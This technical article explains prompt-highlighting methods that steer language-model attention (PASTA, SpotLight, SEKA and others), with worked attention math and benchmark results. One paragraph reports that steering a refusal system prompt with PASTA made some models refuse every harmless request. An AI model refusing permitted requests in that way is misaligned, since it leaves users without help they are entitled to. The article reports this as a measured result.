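# Steering attention heads for prompt highlighting: how the directions are extracted and what they cost in fluency

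## Prompt highlighting and the parts of an attention head

Prompt highlighting makes a language model give more weight to the parts of its prompt that a user has marked, much as bold type and italics emphasize words for human readers. Because the model takes in plain text, software adds the emphasis by changing some of the numbers the model computes while it processes the prompt, leaving the trained parameters alone. *Tell Your Model Where to Attend* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2023) proposed the idea together with a method named PASTA, which edits the model's attention directly. Two later methods, SEKA (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026, *Spectral Attention Steering for Prompt Highlighting*) and PRISM-Δ (Ge, Liu and colleagues, 2026, *PRISM-Δ*), work on vectors inside the model's attention heads and stretch them along directions learned beforehand from example prompts.

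Prompt highlighting is meant to make a model give more weight to text the user has marked. For example, a prompt might say that Kevin Garnett is a professional basketball player, then that he is currently a professional baseball player, and end with the unfinished sentence "Kevin Garnett is a professional". The user has marked the second statement, so the right answer is "baseball player". But the training data described Garnett as a basketball player many times, and that memorised association makes the model more likely to answer "basketball player".

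The marks are usually asterisks around the span. Li and colleagues use them only to work out which words to steer, and delete them before the text goes into the model. The span can be an instruction, a fact or a whole passage, and it doesn't have to be continuous. The basic method doesn't check whether the user marked the right words.

### How a head computes attention

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. Within a layer, an attention step moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward network then processes each token's vector separately. The attention step consists of several heads working in parallel. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) introduced the original transformer in *Attention Is All You Need*. It had eight heads in each attention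 step, and each head worked with vectors of 64 numbers. They reasoned that with only one head, averaging would blur together patterns that separate heads can follow at the same time.

Each head multiplies a token's vector by three learned matrices and so obtains three shorter vectors. The query represents what the token is looking for, the key what other tokens can match it by, and the value what it passes on when they do. For token *i* and an earlier token *j*, the head computes

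$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}, \qquad \alpha_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{m \le i} e^{s_{im}}}, \qquad o_i = \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij}\, v_j$$

Here *d* is the length of the query and key vectors. The first quantity, *s*, is the attention score: the dot product of query and key, scaled down. The second step is the softmax function, which turns a row of scores into attention weights, positive numbers that add up to one. The output *o* is the average of the values under those weights. (Usage varies. Zhang and colleagues write "attention scores" for the numbers after softmax, Li and colleagues for the numbers before it.)

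Dividing by √d keeps the scores in a workable range. If the entries of *q* and *k* are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance *d*, so vectors with more entries tend to give larger scores. Very large scores tend to make softmax put nearly all the weight on one token, and Vaswani and colleagues suspected that the gradients then become too small for training to work well.

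This example uses invented numbers to show one row of the attention matrix. The tokens are "basketball", "baseball" and "professional", in that order, from the Garnett prompt. The row belongs to the last token, whose query is (2, 1, 0, 1). The vectors have four entries, so √d is 2.

| Token | Key | Query · key | Score | e^score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| basketball | (2, 0, 1, 0) | 4 | 2 | 7.389 | 0.665 |
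| baseball | (1, 0, 0, 0) | 2 | 1 | 2.718 | 0.245 |
| professional | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1.000 | 0.090 |

Dividing each exponential by their sum, 11.107, gives the weights. If the three values are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), the head's output is their weighted average, (0.76, 0.33), which leans towards basketball.

Suppose an edit stretches the key of "baseball" from (1, 0, 0, 0) to (3, 0, 0, 0). Its score rises from 1 to 3, so the weights become 0.259, 0.705 and 0.035, and the output moves to (0.29, 0.74). The other two tokens lose weight even though their keys are unchanged, because the row has to add up to one. The effect also depends on the query. If the query's first entry were negative, the same edit would lower the score of "baseball".

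### Masks, shared heads and FlashAttention

The sums in the formula stop at *i* because these models are causal, so a token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens. A mask enforces this by setting the score of every later token to minus infinity, which softmax turns into a weight of zero. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, shows the weights as a matrix with one row per token, where only the lower triangle is filled. In the example, "basketball" comes first, so it puts all its weight on itself.

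Because of the mask, the effect of highlighting depends on where the marked span is in the prompt. Steering a sentence at the start can affect how the model processes everything after it, but if the span is an instruction at the very end, the vectors of the preceding text don't change. The edit can then act only through the instruction's own tokens and the later ones, which are mostly tokens the model generates.

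A second complication is that heads share parts. A model generates text one token at a time, and at every step it has to load the keys and values of all the earlier tokens from memory. *GQA* (Ainslie, Lee-Thorp and colleagues, 2023) identifies this loading as a severe bottleneck and proposes grouped-query attention, which divides the query heads into groups and gives each group one shared key head and one shared value head. The number of groups can range from one, where all query heads share the same keys and values, to the number of query heads, where each has its own, as in the original design. Most modern large language models use the grouped form, according to *HydraHead* (2026), a paper on mixing types of attention.

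SEKA and PRISM-Δ steer the shared unit, the KV head. In a model with 32 query heads and 8 KV heads per layer, four query heads use each key. Each query head still computes its own scores and its own softmax, but an edit to the key affects all four, so it cannot steer one without the others. Ge and colleagues test models from two open families, Alibaba's Qwen3 and Google's Gemma 3. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 has 36 layers with 8 KV heads each, 288 in all. The smaller of the two Gemma models has 136 KV heads and the larger has 384.

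Attention weights also take up memory, because a prompt of *N* tokens produces an *N* × *N* matrix of them for every query head in every layer. Li and colleagues measured resource use on prompts that averaged 4,362 tokens, and at that length one such matrix has about 19 million entries. A standard implementation writes the full matrix of scores to the graphics processor's main memory, reads it back to apply softmax, writes out the weights and then reads them back.

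*FlashAttention* (Dao, Fu and colleagues, 2022) describes an algorithm that avoids this traffic by loading the keys and values in blocks into a small, fast memory on the chip. For each query, the algorithm keeps the largest score so far, a running sum of the exponentials of the scores after subtracting that largest score, and a running output that it rescales as it goes. Suppose the first block of the three-token row above holds the scores 2 and 1. The largest score is 2, and the sum is 1 + e⁻¹ = 1.368. The second block holds the score 0 and adds e⁻² = 0.135, for a total of 1.503. The weight on "basketball" is then 1/1.503 = 0.665, as before.

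The result is therefore exact, although the full matrix is never stored in memory. The extra memory grows with *N* instead of *N*², but the amount of arithmetic still grows with *N*². The survey *Not All Attention Is Equal* (Singh, 2026) describes the later versions of FlashAttention the same way, and adds that sharing KV heads also leaves the softmax exact.

Some highlighting methods, including PASTA, edit the attention weights after the model has computed them, so they need the matrix of attention weights, which FlashAttention does not store. A method that edits keys can do so before the attention computation and then pass the edited keys to FlashAttention as usual.

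### Highlighting and activation steering

Activations are the vectors a network computes as it processes an input. They are computed anew for every prompt, unlike parameters, which stay fixed after training. Activation steering changes these vectors while the model runs. Typically, a researcher feeds the model contrasting texts, such as honest and dishonest statements, finds a direction in activation space that separates the two, and pushes the activations along that direction as the model generates text. Researchers have used steering to make models more honest or safer, and to control style.

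Li and colleagues place these interventions in the feed-forward layers, while Ge and colleagues place them in the residual stream, the running vector that each layer takes as input and adds to. Both edit a token's general representation, not its key.

SEKA and PRISM-Δ reuse these methods, including the contrasting texts and learned directions, but edit only the marked tokens. They are meant to change what the model attends to, not its tone or beliefs. A direction for politeness would make an answer more polite whatever the prompt contained, whereas a highlighting edit is supposed to add no content of its own. The same edit should move the answer towards baseball if the marked sentence is about baseball, and towards a cardinal if the sentence is about a cardinal.

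Li and colleagues state the task in terms of scores. Given a prompt of *T* tokens and a set *H* of marked positions, a method should add a controllable term to the attention score wherever the key belongs to a marked token:

$$s'_{ij} = s_{ij} + \Delta_{ij} \quad \text{for } j \in H$$

Ge and colleagues give a wider definition, in which a method should amplify the influence of the marked tokens on the attention *output*. The output depends on the values as well as the weights, so a method can change what information a marked token contributes as well as how strongly other tokens attend to it. They call these the content channel (values) and the routing channel (keys). The phrase "where the model looks" describes routing but doesn't fit the content channel well.

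Even for keys, the separation from meaning is hard to guarantee. A changed key alters what a head copies, and later layers build on the result, so the edit can spread to anything in the answer. Steering that is too strong can also harm the text. Li and colleagues defend the separation by citing studies of transformer circuits in which queries and keys do the routing, while the values and feed-forward layers hold most of the semantic content. This argument from the architecture is reasonable, but it is not a measurement of whether tone and stated beliefs stay the same as the steering gets stronger.

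### The four tests

Research on these methods relies on a small set of benchmarks. Zhang and colleagues assembled three of the four below from existing datasets, and Li and colleagues added the long-context one. The format of each test determines which span is highlighted, so no user chooses it. The tests therefore measure how well a model uses a highlight but give little evidence of how well people would place one.

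CounterFact prompts contain a new fact that conflicts with one the model has memorised. The Garnett prompt is one example. Another says that Jean Baptiste Pompallier was first a bishop and is currently a cardinal, then asks for his position. The marks go around the new fact. The main metric, the efficacy score, is the percentage of items on which the model gives the first token of the new answer a higher probability than the first token of the old one. The paraphrase score repeats the comparison with reworded questions. Both scores compare only two candidates, so a model can succeed on an item even if it would have continued with a third word.

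BiasBios consists of short professional biographies originally collected to study gender bias in predicting occupations. The highlighted first sentence gives the person's occupation, as in "Winnie is an American photographer living in New York." More sentences about her work follow, some of them distracting, and the prompt ends with "Winnie has the occupation of". The metric is accuracy, the share of biographies for which the model names the right occupation, but papers measure it differently. Zhang and colleagues check whether the right occupation has the highest probability among 28 candidates. Li and colleagues keep the 28 candidates and ignore capitalisation. Ge and colleagues describe searching the generated text for an occupation label. The test items also differ, with Ge and colleagues using the first 5,000 biographies and Li and colleagues using a later part of the dataset.

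Pronoun Change uses the same biographies to test whether a model follows an instruction. A typical text introduces Mary, an associate professor, and continues with "she holds a doctorate". The marked instruction at the end is to replace "she" and "he" with "they" and then give Mary's occupation. A correct answer repeats the biography with "they hold a doctorate".

The original metric counted only pronouns, so an empty answer, with no pronouns left to change, got a perfect score. Li and colleagues replaced it with the P. Score, which multiplies the share of pronouns the model converted by the share of other content words it kept. If a model converts three of four pronouns and keeps 18 of 20 other content words, it scores 0.75 × 0.9 = 0.675. The All-changed P. Score extends the list of pronouns from "she" and "he" to eight forms, including "her", "his" and "himself". It can be higher than the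 basic score despite covering more forms, because a model may convert a larger share of the additional forms than of the basic two.

The P. Score formula that Ge and colleagues print counts the gendered pronouns left in the answer, so a model that dropped "she" would get the same credit as one that wrote "they". Word overlap also barely penalizes grammatical errors such as "they holds a doctorate".

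The last test, Lost-in-the-Middle, is named after language models' known tendency to recall facts from the beginning and end of a long prompt better than facts from the middle. Each prompt starts with the word "Context", lists 30 passages with their titles, and ends with a question and the word "Answer". One passage contains the answer and the other 29 are distractors. Ge and colleagues place the useful passage at seven positions in turn, from first to last, and average the results. The metric is called exact match, but an answer counts as correct if it contains the reference phrase anywhere within its 60-token limit.

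The marking here is unusual because it does not single out the useful passage. In the main set-up, it covers 22 of the 30 passages, from 4 to 25. The useful passage is among them at five of the seven positions. When it comes first or last, every marked passage is a distractor.

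## Raising attention scores without a learned direction

SEKA and PRISM-Δ can steer a model only after researchers have learned directions for it. Simpler methods skip this step by adding emphasis to the prompt text, or by adjusting the attention weights or the model's final output. If they work as well, learning directions isn't worth the effort.

### Emphasis in plain text

The simplest option is to leave the asterisks in the prompt. Zhang and colleagues tried this in 2023 on LLaMA-7B, with mostly poor results. Accuracy on BiasBios rose from 87.4% to 90.6%. But in a test that asked for answers in JSON, a structured data format, the share of valid answers fell from 60.0% to 18.6% with asterisks and to 4.6% with quotation marks. They suggested this may be because such marks rarely appear in training text.

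Newer models respond better to double asterisks, which raised BiasBios accuracy in all five Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models that Li and colleagues tested. The asterisks also raised the CounterFact efficacy score in all five, but never above 58%, whereas SEKA reached at least 98%. Asterisks seem to do little when the marked text contradicts something the model has memorised.

Writing words in capitals can also draw attention to them. In *Attention is Case-Sensitive*, Dillitzer, Sohn and colleagues (2026) changed the letter case of the correct answer in each prompt without changing the wording. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, capitals raised the answer's share of attention by about 2 percentage points, and accuracy rose by 1.85 points when the rest of the prompt was in lower case. Alternating case, as in "wRoNg", raised attention more, by up to 2.8 points, but lowered accuracy by as much as 2.9 points, and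 by 14 points in Llama 3.1 8B.

The accuracy gains also overstate how well the method works, because the capitals always fell on the correct answer, which reveals the answer in a multiple-choice test. Capitals can also change how a word splits into tokens, although Dillitzer and colleagues saw the same attention shift with three types of tokenizer. Capitals had little effect on the two text-only reasoning models in the study, which write out intermediate steps before answering.

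### Comparing outputs with and without the span

Selective Prompt Anchoring works at the other end of the model, on its output. Tian and Zhang (2024), in *Selective Prompt Anchoring for Code Generation*, designed it for models that write code, after observing that the share of attention on the user's prompt falls as the generated program gets longer. For each new token, the model runs once on the full prompt and once on a copy in which neutral filler replaces the marked words. Each run produces a logit, a raw score that softmax later turns into a probability, for every token the model could write next. The difference between the runs estimates what the marked words contribute, and the method adds more of it:

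$$\ell' = \ell_{\text{full}} + (\omega - 1)\,(\ell_{\text{full}} - \ell_{\text{masked}})$$

The anchoring strength ω leaves the output unchanged at 1 and gives the output for the masked prompt at 0. In an invented example using the Garnett prompt, the logits for "basketball" and "baseball" are 3.0 and 2.6 with the full prompt, and 3.2 and 1.0 with the new fact masked. The marked words therefore contribute −0.2 to "basketball" and +1.6 to "baseball". At ω = 1.25, the method adds a quarter of each contribution to the full-prompt logits, giving 2.95 and 3.0, so "baseball" moves ahead.

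The formula is a first-order approximation that extends a straight line through the two measured points, ω = 0 and ω = 1. A real model's response may not be linear, and Tian and Zhang found that performance rises with ω up to a point and then falls. A strength of 1.25 helped in all their settings, but a value tuned on one model hardly transferred to another.

The second run takes a lot of compute because masking the marked words changes the vectors of every later token, so the model can't reuse those tokens' keys and values from the first run. To limit the extra compute, Tian and Zhang apply the method only when the model's first program fails the available tests.

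The method was tested on six code models with 350 million to 33 billion parameters. The largest gain was for the 6.7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-Coder on HumanEval, a set of 164 Python tasks, where the share of tasks solved by the model's first program rose from 75.6% to 88.5%. But the method replaced only programs that had failed the benchmark's own tests, so it could never break a program that already passed. When it was applied to every task, the same model solved 83.2%, a gain of 7.6 points instead of 12.9.

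Tian and Zhang also compared ways of choosing the span. On HumanEval, marking the whole task description raised the score by an average of 5.5 points, marking the entire prompt by 4.8, and marking only the words that human programmers had picked out as important by 3.7. They suggest that marking a narrow span can draw attention away from other words at steps where the model needs them.

The method is less dependable on tasks that don't involve code. In all five models that Li and colleagues tested, it improved CounterFact scores but lowered BiasBios accuracy.

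### Rescaling the attention weights

PASTA edits the attention weights themselves. In each chosen head, it multiplies the weights of all *unmarked* tokens by a small number *c* and then rescales the row so that it adds up to one again:

$$\alpha'_{ij} = \begin{cases} \alpha_{ij}/Z_i & \text{if token } j \text{ is marked} \\ c\,\alpha_{ij}/Z_i & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here *Z* is the sum of the row after the multiplication. Zhang and colleagues set *c* to 0.01. Applied to the three-token row from the Garnett example, with "baseball" marked, the rule gives:

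| Token | Weight before | After multiplying | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| basketball | 0.665 | 0.0067 | 0.026 |
| baseball (marked) | 0.245 | 0.2447 | 0.970 |
| professional | 0.090 | 0.0009 | 0.004 |

The marked token's share rises from about a quarter to 97%. A span that starts with 1% of a row's attention would end up with about 50%.

Shrinking the unmarked weights has the same effect as multiplying the marked ones by 100, but Zhang and colleagues consider it more numerically stable. They chose multiplication over addition because it preserves the relative differences within the span. If two marked tokens have weights of 0.20 and 0.05, the first still has four times the weight of the second after multiplication, whereas adding 5 to both would make them nearly equal. They also warn against setting *c* to zero, which would stop the steered heads from attending to the rest of the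 prompt.

Steering has a strong effect even at 0.01. On the JSON test, steering every head in LLaMA-7B gave worse results than no steering, so PASTA steers only a subset of heads that it selects by trial.

PASTA as published needs the full attention matrix only because it changes the attention weights after softmax. Multiplying a token's weight by 100 and then rescaling is equivalent to adding ln 100, or about 4.6, to the token's score before softmax. An attention routine that accepted such an addition could produce the same weights without storing the matrix.

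### Letting program analysis choose the span

PASTA relies on someone to mark the text. *Post-hoc Attention Steering of Large Language Models for Robust Code Understanding* (Rong, Yadavally and Nguyen, 2026) adapts it to a task where software can do the marking. The paper's system, CodeSteer, helps models read obfuscated code, which is deliberately made hard to follow by renaming variables, adding useless statements or complicating the order of execution. The program still does the same thing, but a model can no longer guess its purpose from a function name such as "binomialCoefficient".

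To predict a program's output, CodeSteer first traces which statements depend on the input and which can affect the output. It keeps the statements that do both, along with the conditions that control them. It then gives each prompt token a relevance value *p* and multiplies the token's attention weight by $(p + \varepsilon)^\beta$ before rescaling the row. The exponent β sets the strength, and ε is a tiny constant that keeps the weights of irrelevant tokens above zero. The emphasis is graded, whereas PASTA uses two levels. CodeSteer applies it to about a quarter of the heads in a band of late layers, and only while the model writes its answer.

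Rong and colleagues tested four models on 3,300 true-or-false questions about the behaviour of Java programs. On the questions derived from HumanEval, obfuscation cut the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B from 76.5% to 64.0%, and steering raised it to 77.4%. The weakest result was for DeepSeek-6.7B on a second benchmark, CruxEval. Obfuscation cut its accuracy from 79.0% to 66.9%, and steering raised it only to 70.3%, recovering about 28% of the loss.

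Telling the model in words to focus on the same tokens brought Qwen2.5-7B to 73.0% on the HumanEval questions, and in the weak DeepSeek case it worked as well as steering. In the other seven combinations of model and benchmark, steering recovered more on the first attempt. The steered models also wrote longer reasoning, so part of the gain may come from working through the program in more steps.

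### Setting a target share

PASTA pushes equally hard whether or not a head already attends to the span. SpotLight, a method by Venkateswaran and Contractor (2025), in *Spotlight Your Instructions*, first measures how much attention the span has. For each query, it adds up the weights on the marked tokens to get the current share, ψ_cur. If this is below a target ψ, it adds the same bias to the score of every marked token and applies softmax again:

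$$b_i = \ln\frac{\psi}{\psi_{\text{cur}}(i)}, \qquad \psi_{\text{new}}(i) = \frac{\psi}{1 + \psi - \psi_{\text{cur}}(i)}$$

SpotLight does nothing if the span's share of attention already meets the target, which Venkateswaran and Contractor set to 0.1 throughout their main experiments. In the Garnett row, "baseball" already has 0.245, so SpotLight would add no bias. A span with a share of 0.02 would get a bias of ln 5, or 1.61, which would raise its share to 0.093.

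The result falls slightly short of the target because the bias multiplies the marked weights by five but not the others, so the row adds up to more than one and softmax scales everything down. The shortfall is small for low targets. With a target of 0.1, the new share is always at least 0.091, but with a target of 0.5, "baseball" would reach only 0.398. Hitting the target exactly would take a slightly larger bias, $\log\frac{\psi(1-\psi_{\text{cur}})}{\psi_{\text{cur}}(1-\psi)}$.

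SpotLight steers every head in every layer, so it needs no search for suitable heads. Steering all heads with PASTA harmed the output, and PASTA's larger increase in attention probably explains much of the difference. PASTA would raise a 2% share of attention to about 67%, compared with 9% for SpotLight. However, SpotLight must read the attention weights to find the current share, which rules out some caching optimisations and uses more memory.

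Venkateswaran and Contractor tested seven instruction-tuned models with 3 to 72 billion parameters on IFEval, ManyIFEval and HotpotQA. IFEval has 541 prompts, each with one to three instructions that a program can check, such as a minimum word count. ManyIFEval has 1,000 prompts with ten instructions each. HotpotQA questions require combining two facts from ten paragraphs. The highlighted span was the list of instructions in IFEval and ManyIFEval, and the two supporting facts in HotpotQA. The averages below were calculated from the seven models' published scores.

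| Test and measure | Unsteered | PASTA | SpotLight |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval, all instructions followed | 43.0% | 43.9% | 50.7% |
| ManyIFEval, all instructions followed | 16.9% | 17.9% | 22.7% |
| HotpotQA, exact match | 50.4% | 51.7% | 54.7% |

SpotLight beat the unsteered model in every case on these three tests. The HotpotQA gain is modest, given that the marks were directly on the facts needed. For IFEval, the researchers had another model rewrite the prompts to separate the instructions from the task, so the scores don't measure how well SpotLight handles instructions scattered through ordinary text.

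They also marked a system prompt (the standing instructions before a user's message) that told models to refuse certain topics. SpotLight made models refuse harmful requests more often and, on average, answer slightly more harmless ones. Raising the target made models refuse even more harmful requests, but also more harmless ones. With PASTA, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B refused every harmless request.

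### A fixed bias and a stretched key

PASTA in effect adds about 4.6 to the attention score of every marked token in a steered head, whatever the query. SpotLight adds a bias that varies by query, but only to make up a shortfall in attention to the marked tokens. The bias is never negative, and for a given query it is the same for every marked token. Neither method checks whether the marked word is relevant to the query.

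SEKA adds to the key a multiple of the part that lies along its learned directions. In simplified form, with a projection *P* that keeps only that part and a gain *g* that sets the strength, the edit and its effect on the score are

$$k'_j = k_j + gPk_j, \qquad s'_{ij} = s_{ij} + \frac{g\; q_i \cdot (Pk_j)}{\sqrt{d}}$$

The added term contains the query. If *P* keeps only the first entry, a gain of 2 stretches the "baseball" key from (1, 0, 0, 0) to (3, 0, 0, 0), as in the earlier example. The table compares this stretch with a fixed bias of 2 for three queries.

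| Query | Original score | With fixed bias | With stretched key |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1, 0, 1) | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| (0, 1, 0, 1) | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| (−2, 1, 0, 1) | −1 | 1 | −3 |

The two methods agree for the first query. The second query has no component along the stretched direction, so only the fixed bias has an effect. The third query points opposite to the stretched direction, so the stretched key loses attention.

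Within the highlighted span, a fixed bias keeps the tokens in the same order of attention, while stretching their keys can reorder them, because some keys lie more along the chosen direction than others. This could help a head attend more to the useful words in a long passage than to the rest. But stretching a word's key doesn't guarantee it more attention, because the effect depends on whether the model's queries align with that direction.

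## Extracting directions from contrasting prompts

To find its directions, SEKA runs the same sentence through the model with a relevant question in front of it, with an irrelevant question, and with no question, and records how the keys change. It uses the recorded keys to compute a projection for each KV head, then stores these projections and reuses them for later prompts.

### One text, three readings

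Li and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o write 100 examples, each with two unrelated sentences and a question about each one. They told it not to repeat entities, themes or question types. In the paper's example, the sentences are "The portfolio manager allocates capital across equities and bonds" and "The climate model simulates sea-level rise under different scenarios", and the questions ask what the manager allocates and what the model simulates. Both answers, "capital" and "sea-level rise", appear word for word in the sentences.

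| Condition | In front of the portfolio sentence | In front of the climate sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | nothing | nothing |
| Positive (relevant) | portfolio question | climate question |
| Negative (irrelevant) | climate question | portfolio question |

Each sentence gives one contrastive triplet, so 100 examples with two sentences each give 200 triplets. Every question appears once as the relevant question and once as the irrelevant one, which helps balance out effects of its length or wording.

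In each reading, the software records only the keys at the answer tokens. The question has to come before the sentence because of the causal mask. If it came after, "capital" would have the same key in all three readings.

Most of the benchmark prompts have the opposite order. In CounterFact, BiasBios and Lost-in-the-Middle, the question or unfinished sentence comes last, so the model computes the keys of the marked tokens before it reaches the question. Those keys are closest to the neutral reading. In effect, the user's mark indicates which tokens are relevant, as the question would if it came first.

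The evidence that relevance changes keys in a regular way comes from Qwen3-1.7B, which has 28 layers with 8 KV heads each. Li and colleagues took 26 answer spans from 10 pairs of positive and negative prompts, reduced their keys to two dimensions, and drew an arrow from each span's negative key to its positive key. In some heads, the arrows pointed in broadly the same direction even though the spans were about different things.

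This sample is small, and some of the shift could come from repeated words rather than relevance. In the example prompts, the relevant question repeats "portfolio manager" and "across equities and bonds" from the sentence, while the irrelevant one shares almost no words with it. Adding irrelevant questions that reuse the sentence's words, such as one about the portfolio manager's age, would help separate the two effects.

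### From keys to directions

For each KV head, the neutral keys form a matrix *H* with one row per answer token. The keys from the positive and negative readings form *H*⁺ and *H*⁻, with the tokens in the same order. With *n* tokens, SEKA computes two cross-covariance matrices:

$$\Omega^+ = \frac{H^\top H^+}{n}, \qquad \Omega^- = \frac{H^\top H^-}{n}$$

Each matrix has one row and one column for each entry of a key. A large value means that an entry of the neutral key and an entry of the key read after a question tend to be large together.

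Singular value decomposition (SVD) then splits each matrix separately into paired directions, each with a singular value that measures its strength:

$$\Omega^+ = U^+ S^+ (V^+)^\top, \qquad \Omega^- = U^- S^- (V^-)^\top$$

The columns of *U* are directions in the space of neutral keys, and the columns of *V* are the corresponding directions in the space of keys computed after a question. SEKA uses only *U*, which suits prompts where the question comes last.

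A small invented case has two answer tokens and keys with two entries. The neutral keys are (2, 0) and (0, 1). The relevant question changes the first key to (3, 0), and the irrelevant question changes nothing. The matrices are then

$$\Omega^+ = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Omega^- = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

Ω⁺ and Ω⁻ both have the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1). In Ω⁺ the singular values are 3 and 0.5, so the first direction accounts for 86% of their sum. In Ω⁻ it accounts for 80% of the sum.

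An energy threshold γ determines how many directions SEKA keeps. SEKA takes the strongest directions from Ω⁺, adding them in order until their singular values make up at least a share γ of the total. It removes the strongest directions from Ω⁻ by the same rule and keeps the rest. If the kept directions are the columns of a matrix *U*, the projection is $P = UU^\top$. With γ = 0.8, the positive projection in the example keeps (1, 0) and the negative one keeps (0, 1). With γ = 0.9, the strongest direction alone falls short of the threshold, so the positive projection includes both directions and keeps the entire key.

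The weak directions of Ω⁻ are where neutral keys have least in common with keys read after an irrelevant question. But a direction can also be weak because keys have small components along it, and stretching such a direction changes little. Similarly, the strongest direction of Ω⁺ may mostly reflect what all keys share, because SEKA doesn't subtract the average key first. PRISM-Δ subtracts one matrix from the other to try to remove this shared part.

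### The edit to the key

For each marked token in a steered head, SEKA adds part of both projections to the key:

$$k' = k + \frac{g^+P^+k + g^-P^-k}{2}$$

The gains *g*⁺ and *g*⁻ are set separately. A projection splits the key into a part along the chosen directions and a part at right angles to them. With *g*⁻ at zero, the edit multiplies the first part by 1 + *g*⁺/2 and leaves the second unchanged. For example, if the chosen direction is (1, 0) and *g*⁺ = 1, the key (2, 1) becomes (3, 1).

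Despite its name, the negative projection is also meant to be amplified. If both gains are 1 in the two-entry example, the key becomes (3, 1.5), which is the original key multiplied by 1.5. The two matrices have the same directions in the same order, and one projection keeps the strong directions while the other keeps the rest. Equal gains therefore scale every direction equally, and the selection of directions has no effect.

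SEKA rarely uses the negative projection. Li and colleagues tuned the settings for five models on three tests, and *g*⁻ was zero in 12 of the 15 cases. The exceptions were the three Qwen3 models on BiasBios. When *g*⁻ is zero, the readings with irrelevant questions don't affect the directions, but SEKA still uses those readings to choose which heads to steer. Random projections in the chosen heads also raise some scores considerably, so the learned directions don't account for the whole effect.

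The other settings vary widely by task, although the example prompts are the same. For Qwen3-8B, the tuned *g*⁺ was 2.40 on CounterFact, which multiplied the chosen part of the key by 2.2, and 0.19 on Pronoun Change, which multiplied it by about 1.1. The energy threshold ranged from 0.70 to 0.998 across models and tests. Li and colleagues describe the relevance subspace for a given task as "universal", but its size and strength still have to be tuned for each model.

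### The technique SEKA adapts

The decomposition comes from SEA, an activation-steering method that Qiu, Zhao and colleagues introduced in *Spectral Editing of Activations for Large Language Model Alignment* (2024). SEA is designed to make models more truthful and less biased, so it uses positive examples such as truthful answers and negative examples such as hallucinated ones. Like SEKA, it computes these two cross-covariance matrices and keeps the strongest directions of one and the weakest of the other.

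SEA edits the output of the feed-forward network at the last token, while SEKA edits the keys of marked tokens. SEA also replaces the activation with its projections onto the kept directions and rescales the result, which removes everything outside those directions. For example, if SEA keeps only the (1, 0) direction, the vector (2, 1) becomes (2, 0), then about (2.24, 0) after rescaling to the original length. SEKA instead stretches the vector along that direction to give (3, 1), which keeps the second component.

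This changes what the negative examples do. In SEA, keeping only the weak directions of Ω⁻ removes the strong ones, which are most associated with hallucinated text. SEKA adds the weak directions to a key that still contains the strong ones, so it suppresses nothing. This may partly explain why tuning so often set *g*⁻ to zero.

The threshold rules differ too, because SEA squares the singular values before adding them up. With singular values of 3 and 0.5, the first direction accounts for 86% of the plain sum but 97% of the squared sum. So SEA can keep fewer strong directions than SEKA at the same threshold.

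### When a stretched key loses attention

Putting the edited key into the formula for the attention score gives

$$s'_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k'_j}{\sqrt d} = s_{ij} + \frac{g^+\, q_i \cdot (P^+k_j) + g^-\, q_i \cdot (P^-k_j)}{2\sqrt d}$$

For a single direction *u*, the product *q* · (*Pk*) equals (*q* · *u*)(*k* · *u*). As in the earlier comparison with a fixed bias, stretching the key along *u* reduces attention to the marked token when this product is negative. With several directions, the products are added together, so positive and negative ones can cancel.

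The table below shows the effect of applying a positive and a negative gain to the key (2, 1) along the direction (1, 0). The gain is the total multiplier, so 0.5 corresponds to *g*⁺ = 1 and *g*⁻ = 0 in SEKA's formula.

| Query | Query · key before | After a gain of 0.5 | After a gain of −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| (−1, 1) | −1 | −2 | 0 |

Dividing by √2 turns a change of 1 in the product into a change of 0.71 in the score. The positive gain roughly doubles the marked token's weight relative to any unmarked token for the query (1, 1) and roughly halves it for the query (−1, 1).

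A high energy threshold doesn't prevent such losses. If the projection keeps the whole key, the edit multiplies the score by 1 + *g*⁺/2, which raises positive scores and lowers negative ones. SEKA doesn't check the sign of each query's score, but the benchmark gains suggest that the queries that matter for the answer often point the same way as the marked keys.

### Negative gains

The most puzzling setting is the *g*⁺ of −0.50 selected by tuning for Gemma3-12B on Pronoun Change. It shrinks the chosen part of the marked keys by a quarter, yet it raised the P. Score from 93.92% to 97.70%. Ge and colleagues also chose a negative gain for PRISM-Δ on this model and test.

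One possible explanation is that the queries that matter in this model mostly point away from the marked keys along the learned directions. Shrinking the keys would then raise their scores, as in the last row of the table, and the edit would still direct attention towards the instruction. Alternatively, the edit may reduce attention to the instruction and improve the answer for some other reason, so it would not be highlighting in the usual sense. Measuring *q* · (*Pk*) at the marked tokens would distinguish between these two explanations. The result could also be due to chance, because Li and colleagues tuned this test on a small development set.

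A user can't tell from the sign of the gain alone whether a setting raises or lowers attention. Someone moving SEKA to a new model would need to test both positive and negative gains, or inspect the attention weights on a few prompts.

### AdaSEKA's expert projections

AdaSEKA, a variant from the same paper, chooses its directions separately for each prompt. It stores four sets of directions, which Li and colleagues call experts, and mixes them according to the information the prompt appears to require.

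One expert comes from the synthetic sentences. The other three come from CounterFact, BiasBios and HotpotQA, each using 200 randomly chosen training items. One CounterFact item, for example, gives Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue first as French and then as currently English, and the positive reading begins with a question about her native language. For HotpotQA, the software records the keys of all the supporting facts. The experts use only the neutral and positive readings, so AdaSEKA has no negative projection.

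The instructions published with Li and colleagues' code list a slightly different set, with Pronoun Change in place of HotpotQA. In both versions, some experts are built from training examples from the datasets used in the tests, while SEKA's directions come only from synthetic sentences. Better scores for AdaSEKA could therefore come from this closer match as well as from mixing the experts.

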